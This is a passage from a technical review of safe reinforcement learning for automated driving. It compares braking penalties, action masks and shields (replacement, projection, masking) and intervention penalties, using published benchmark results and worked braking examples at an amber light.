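### Could a braking penalty suppress useful braking?

Zabounidis and colleagues ran their tests on games, and their proof covers agents that choose from a list of actions and whose features do not change during training. Kumar and colleagues' agents output a continuous acceleration, with no separate score for "brake", so the proof does not apply to them directly. But these agents share weights across states, so an update that reduces braking in one state may also reduce it in similar ones.

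The theorem describes an action that has been invalid in every state so far, which is not true of braking in general. An agent that follows other cars and stops at red lights often brakes usefully, and the updates from those occasions counteract suppression. The risk is greater in situations that require braking but are rare in training.

One such situation could arise at amber if the leader brakes sharply just before the line. The agent should brake too, and the 2025 penalty exempts it in this case. But most of its state values are similar to those in cases where it lost reward for braking. If training contained few sudden stops at this point, the agent might brake too gently or too late.

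Kumar and colleagues' override would prevent many of the resulting collisions, but it would make the agent's mistake hard to see in the results. To detect suppression, researchers would need to record both the agent's own command and the car's actual braking in these situations.

### Three kinds of shield on the same tasks

Krasowski and colleagues tested whether penalizing an agent for proposing unsafe actions is still useful when a shield already blocks them. They compared replacement, projection and masking on two control problems: keeping a pendulum upright, and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane steady at a target point.

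The experiments used five algorithms: SAC, DQN, two versions of PPO (one with continuous and one with discrete actions) and TD3, a refinement of DDPG. Each configuration had ten training runs with different random seeds. All three shields used the same set of safe states.

All the shields prevented every safety violation, as expected from the theory, while the unshielded agents continued to break the limits even after learning levelled off. Shielded agents also received higher rewards at the start of training and learned about as fast as unshielded ones, or faster. On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave a higher reward, averaged over the five algorithms, than projection or masking. It also intervened considerably less often than projection.

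Projection moved unsafe actions to the edge of the safe set, so after a few unsafe proposals in a row, very few safe actions were left. The car 35 m from an obstacle had the same problem. Small numerical errors could also leave the projection's optimization without a solution.

Masking performed well with discrete actions. The linear mask for continuous actions did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

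This ranking may not carry over to driving. In both tasks, the safest state is also the one the agent is trying to reach, so a safer action usually helps with the task. A car's failsafe action is full braking, which prevents progress. A random safe action could also make a car brake hard for no reason. A quadrotor can tolerate a sudden, unnecessary maneuver more easily because it has no passengers and no traffic behind it.

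### What the agent learns from an intervention

When a shield changes an action, designers must decide what the agent records. Suppose the agent proposes an acceleration of +1 m/s² and the shield applies −0.31 m/s² instead. The agent can store its proposal with the reward that followed, or store the applied action. It can also store its proposal with an intervention penalty subtracted from the reward, or store the penalized proposal and the applied action as separate entries.

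Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices for replacement and projection. They left out masking because a masked agent never proposes an unsafe action. For both methods, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and a constant penalty was enough. These agents also earned more reward than the average unshielded agent.

Storing the applied action instead improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. The decline was largest for PPO, because it is designed to train on data from its current policy, and a replacement action can be very different from anything that policy would have chosen.

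The shield already prevented violations, so the penalty must help in some other way. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, trace its benefit to a loss of information that they call action aliasing. Projection turns many different unsafe actions into the same safe one, so they all lead to the same next state and reward. Without the penalty, the agent cannot learn which of them were closer to being safe.

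For the car at 35 m, projection replaces every acceleration above −0.31 m/s² with −0.31. The last two columns of the table show the reward lost under a constant penalty of 1 and under a penalty equal to the squared distance between the proposed and applied actions.

| Proposed acceleration | Applied acceleration | Constant penalty | Squared-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
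| 0 | −0.31 m/s² | 1 | 0.10 |
| +1 m/s² | −0.31 m/s² | 1 | 1.7 |
| +2 m/s² | −0.31 m/s² | 1 | 5.4 |

Without a penalty, a perfect critic would give the last three proposals the same value. An actor that proposes +1 and improves by moving towards higher estimates would get no signal to move in either direction. The squared-distance penalty makes 0 better than +1, and −0.31 better still, so the actor can move gradually back to the safe range.

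The constant penalty is the same for every unsafe proposal, so the critic's estimate stays flat beyond −0.31. An agent can still learn from the drop at the edge if it explores both sides. According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier work found that agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none, and a 2025 study with real quadrotors confirmed this.

Replacement also hides the differences between unsafe actions, because once the shield rejects a proposal, what happens next depends only on the state and the replacement rule. But replacement can create a sharp change in reward at the edge of the safe range, even without a penalty. If the agent proposes −0.31, the car applies it. If the agent proposes 0, the car brakes fully at −4 under failsafe replacement, or at about −2.2 on average under random replacement. If harder braking earns less reward,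 the agent has an incentive to stay within the safe range. With projection, the applied acceleration is −0.31 for both proposals. This difference may partly explain why replacement performed better in the benchmark.

Linear masking maps each of the agent's outputs to a different acceleration, as long as the safe range is wider than a single value, so the agent can tell the effects of its outputs apart.

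### When an intervention penalty helps

Markgraf and colleagues tested projection with a squared-distance penalty on four tasks. They trained each TD3 agent seven times and evaluated each resulting policy with ten random seeds. The table shows results for the quadrotor and the pendulum at different penalty weights. The returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Penalty weight | Quadrotor, interventions | Quadrotor, return | Pendulum, interventions | Pendulum, return |
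|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 194.2 | −49.4 | 0.01 | −11.5 |
| 0.1 | 170.1 | −49.8 | 0.03 | −13.2 |
| 0.5 | 64.2 | −43.8 | 0 | −29.3 |
| 1 | 65.6 | −43.3 | 0.07 | −23.3 |
| 2 | 45.9 | −42.8 | 0 | −45.5 |

Without a penalty, the quadrotor agent relied on the shield almost constantly. The largest penalty reduced the shield's interventions by 76 per cent and improved the average return by 13 per cent. The improvement in return is less certain because returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 7 without the penalty and 12 with it.

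On the pendulum, the same penalty made the average return about four times worse. Even without a penalty, the trained agent hardly ever triggered the shield, so the penalty could prevent few interventions. With this penalty, the agent never triggered the shield during the tests, so subtracted penalties cannot explain the lower return. The agent seems to have learned to stay further from the edge of the safe set than the task required.

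In a third task, a simulated robot had to take the shortest path to a goal with obstacles in the way, so the best route ran close to the unsafe region. The penalty helped less reliably here, and with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm that samples actions from a learned distribution, every remedy made performance slightly worse. This task is closer to driving than the first two in one respect, because a car that has to follow traffic closely or stop just short of a line also operates near the limit. A large intervention penalty could therefore make the car stay further back than necessary.

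The fourth task was to manage a building's battery and heat pump. The penalty improved A2C's results slightly on this task and significantly on the pendulum and the quadrotor. On the pendulum, the same kind of penalty therefore helped one algorithm and harmed another.

### Treating the shield as part of the policy

In all the examples so far, the agent treats the shield as part of its environment and learns only from the results. Designers can also build the shield into the policy, so that training calculates how changing the proposed action would change the applied action. This makes action aliasing worse for algorithms such as TD3, whose actor outputs a single action, even though it seems more informative.

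In the braking example, changing the proposal from +1 to +0.9 leaves the applied acceleration at −0.31. Because the change has no effect, the actor receives no update, however accurate the critic is. If the shield is instead treated as part of the environment, small errors in the critic's estimates may still produce an update to the actor.

The quadrotor results reflect this problem. With the shield built into the policy and no remedy, the average return was −66.3, compared with −49.4 when the shield was part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues trained a second critic to estimate future intervention penalties and used it to steer the actor away from proposing unsafe actions. At a penalty weight of 2, this raised the return to −44.3, about the same as the −42.8 of the simpler design with a reward penalty.

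Another remedy adds the squared distance directly to the actor's training objective. It raised the return to −49.3, but the shield still intervened about 193 times. This method moves proposals only as far as the edge of the safe set, whereas the second critic can move them further inside if that avoids later interventions.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that without penalties, the best achievable return is the same wherever designers place the shield. For algorithms such as A2C, the updates are also identical. For TD3, building the shield into the policy took about 3 to 12 times as much computing time, so a car's designers would need a clear performance gain to justify it.

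### Intervention penalties and braking penalties

For a car, penalizing a shield's interventions would often have the opposite effect to penalizing infeasible braking. A shield that protects against a stationary obstacle intervenes when the car brakes too little, so penalizing its interventions encourages the agent to brake earlier, whereas the 2025 penalty encourages it not to brake.

Overestimating the stopping distance therefore has different effects with a shield and with an infeasible-braking penalty. With a shield, the intervention penalty teaches the agent to slow down too soon, which wastes time. With an infeasible-braking penalty, the overestimate discourages stops the car could make, as in the 2025 reward. An error in the size of the penalty is also less dangerous with a shield. On the pendulum, an excessive penalty reduced the agent's reward, but the shield could still block unsafe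 actions.

Kumar and colleagues' reward has no penalty for triggering the override, so their agents could come to depend on it. Adding one would take care, because an agent that follows at the desired gap triggers the override whenever the leader slows slightly. With a penalty, the agent would probably learn to leave more space, which would lower its gap reward somewhat, and the designer would have to decide whether the extra distance was desirable.

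### Evidence from driving tasks

Some comparisons of shields involve driving. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of provably safe reinforcement learning, including several on car following or motorway driving.

For adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front, Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that an agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. On motorways, however, Wang found that masked agents reached their goals less often than agents with projection. The masked agents had only three actions, while the others could choose from a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this coarse choice may explain the difference, since removing one of so few actions takes away a large share of the agent's control over the car.

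Shields also helped driving agents learn. Cheng and colleagues (2019) used barrier functions in a car-following task, and their agent learned faster than an unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues (2020) found that shields sped up learning and improved final performance in adaptive cruise control, whether the shields replaced actions or masked them.

None of these experiments directly compares a penalty, a mask and a shield on the same braking task. Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with masks, but in a strategy game. Krasowski et al. and Markgraf et al. compared shields with and without intervention penalties, but on tasks that did not involve braking a car. Krasowski et al. also note that the safety requirements in this field vary little, and give waiting at a red light as an example of the more complex rules in real traffic.

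A fair comparison would give every agent the same reward, braking delay and rule for deciding which stops are infeasible, and change only how the system applies the rule. Researchers would need to count red-light crossings, interventions and infeasible braking commands separately, and to start cars at distances on both sides of the boundary between feasible and infeasible stops. They should also test the methods with that boundary misplaced, because the methods can then fail in different ways.

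Suppose the rule uses Kumar and colleagues' stopping distance of 78.75 m, and the car is again 60 m from the line when a 3 s amber begins. An agent with a penalty loses reward for braking but can still stop if the rest of the reward makes stopping worthwhile. A mask that removes every braking action, or a shield that replaces braking with a constant speed, prevents the agent from braking at all. By the time the light turns red, the car is too close to stop before the line. With the correct boundary of 28.1 m, all three methods would let the agent brake as soon as the amber began.
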